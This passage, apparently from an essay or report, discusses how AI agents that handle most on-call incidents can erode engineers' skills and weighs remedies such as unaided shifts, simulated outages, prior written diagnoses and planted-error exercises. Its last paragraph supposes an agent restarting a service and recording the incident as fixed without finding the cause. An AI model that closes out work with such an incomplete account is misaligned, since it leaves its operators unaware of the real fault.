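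Hardly anyone has measured these effects in on-call engineers, so this section relies on studies of pilots, doctors and programmers. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* studied eight on-call engineers, but it examined how they kept runbooks up to date. The engineers took weekly turns during the eight weeks the agent was active, so each had about one week on call with it, which is too short to detect a loss of skill. Even across all professions, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the field evidence for skill loss as "one contested observational study, a template from aviation," and some small or correlational findings. It adds that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way.

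### From 24 incidents a year to five

An engineer who handles 24 incidents a year has one about every two weeks. If an agent takes 80% of them, the engineer is left with 4.8 a year, or one about every eleven weeks. If incidents arrive at random, the engineer then has a 20% chance of getting none in any given four months (*e*⁻¹·⁶), compared with 0.03% without the agent. Four months was long enough for the pilots in the 1971 experiment to lose much of their mental skill.

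The loss is smaller when measured in hours. With the times from the earlier example, the engineer used to spend 9.6 hours a year on routine incidents and 14.4 on complex ones. If the agent takes only the routine ones, it removes 80% of the engineer's incidents but only 40% of the hours. An experienced engineer still gets as many complex incidents as before and may stay reasonably sharp, but a new engineer has to start with the complex ones.

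A company could give each engineer more incidents by halving the rotation from eight people to four. Each would then get 9.6 a year but would be on call twice as often. Palcuie mentions that a small rotation also gives people a strong reason to fix the causes of pages between shifts, because they get paged often. An agent that handles the pages also weakens that motive.

### Putting the practice back

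The most direct remedy is to have engineers work some shifts without the agent. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. At one plant she knew, operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that the US aviation regulator expects pilots to keep practicing manual flight. The Norwegian trial is consistent with regular unaided work preserving or restoring skill, but nobody seems to have tested shifts without the agent for on-call engineers.

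Customers would face longer outages when engineers practice investigating without the agent's help, so it makes sense to limit this practice to minor daytime incidents. The agent can investigate silently and show its findings if the engineer is stuck after ten minutes. The company also has to block other AI tools. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot, despite explicit warnings.

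Engineers can practice on simulated outages without putting customers at risk. In one offered by Rootly and Uptime Labs, an engineer leads the response to a failing online shop while language models play the chief executive and customer support. This gives practice in leading a response, which routine incidents hardly did. The checkout shop could also have engineers diagnose faults it introduces into its own test copy, as it does to test the agent.

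The main evidence for simulators is that aviation relies on them. Kalache reports that US airline captains must have training or a proficiency check every six months. Bainbridge warns that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies for finding such faults. The trainer can still use faults that the engineers haven't seen.

If eight engineers each spend an hour a month on a simulated outage, that takes 96 hours a year and costs $9,600 at $100 an hour. The shop loses more than that in ten minutes of failed checkouts. Preparing the exercises costs extra, but even if that doubled the total, shortening one serious outage a year by 20 minutes would cover it. Google's word "counterproductive" therefore seems too strong for a shop like this, although nobody has shown that the exercises would save those 20 minutes.

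An engineer can also write down a diagnosis before reading the agent's. The learning studies support this indirectly, since people kept more skill when they did some of the reasoning themselves. Writing one first should also make a new engineer less likely to accept a confident wrong answer. But Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. During an outage, one sentence is enough, and an engineer who is already awake could write it while the agent gathers evidence. These diagnoses would also give the company a record of how often its engineers are right without help, which hardly any company seems to have.

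Planting errors in an agent's findings takes more care. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because the operator would stop trusting it. An engineer who knows that some findings in real incidents are planted might waste time in an outage disproving a correct one. It is safer to plant errors only in exercises and to tell people so. The results will somewhat overstate how many errors engineers catch in real incidents, because people who expect errors look harder for them. Results also need to be pooled across engineers, because a few planted errors per person give only a rough estimate. If one engineer catches seven of ten, their true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If eight engineers catch 56 of 80, the team's average is probably between 59% and 80%.

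The easiest remedy is to review incidents the agent has already closed, but reading its account may not teach much. Kalache compares this to watching Serena Williams play tennis. A review is better practice if the engineer first sees only the alert and the telemetry, commits to a cause and an action, and then compares them with the agent's. Palcuie used to have less experienced colleagues write the postmortem after an incident so they would learn how the system fits together. Claude now writes his first drafts, but a team could still give a junior engineer one closed incident a month to explain from the raw evidence. If the agent restarted the checkout and recorded the incident as fixed, the engineer might be the first to ask why the connection pool was full.
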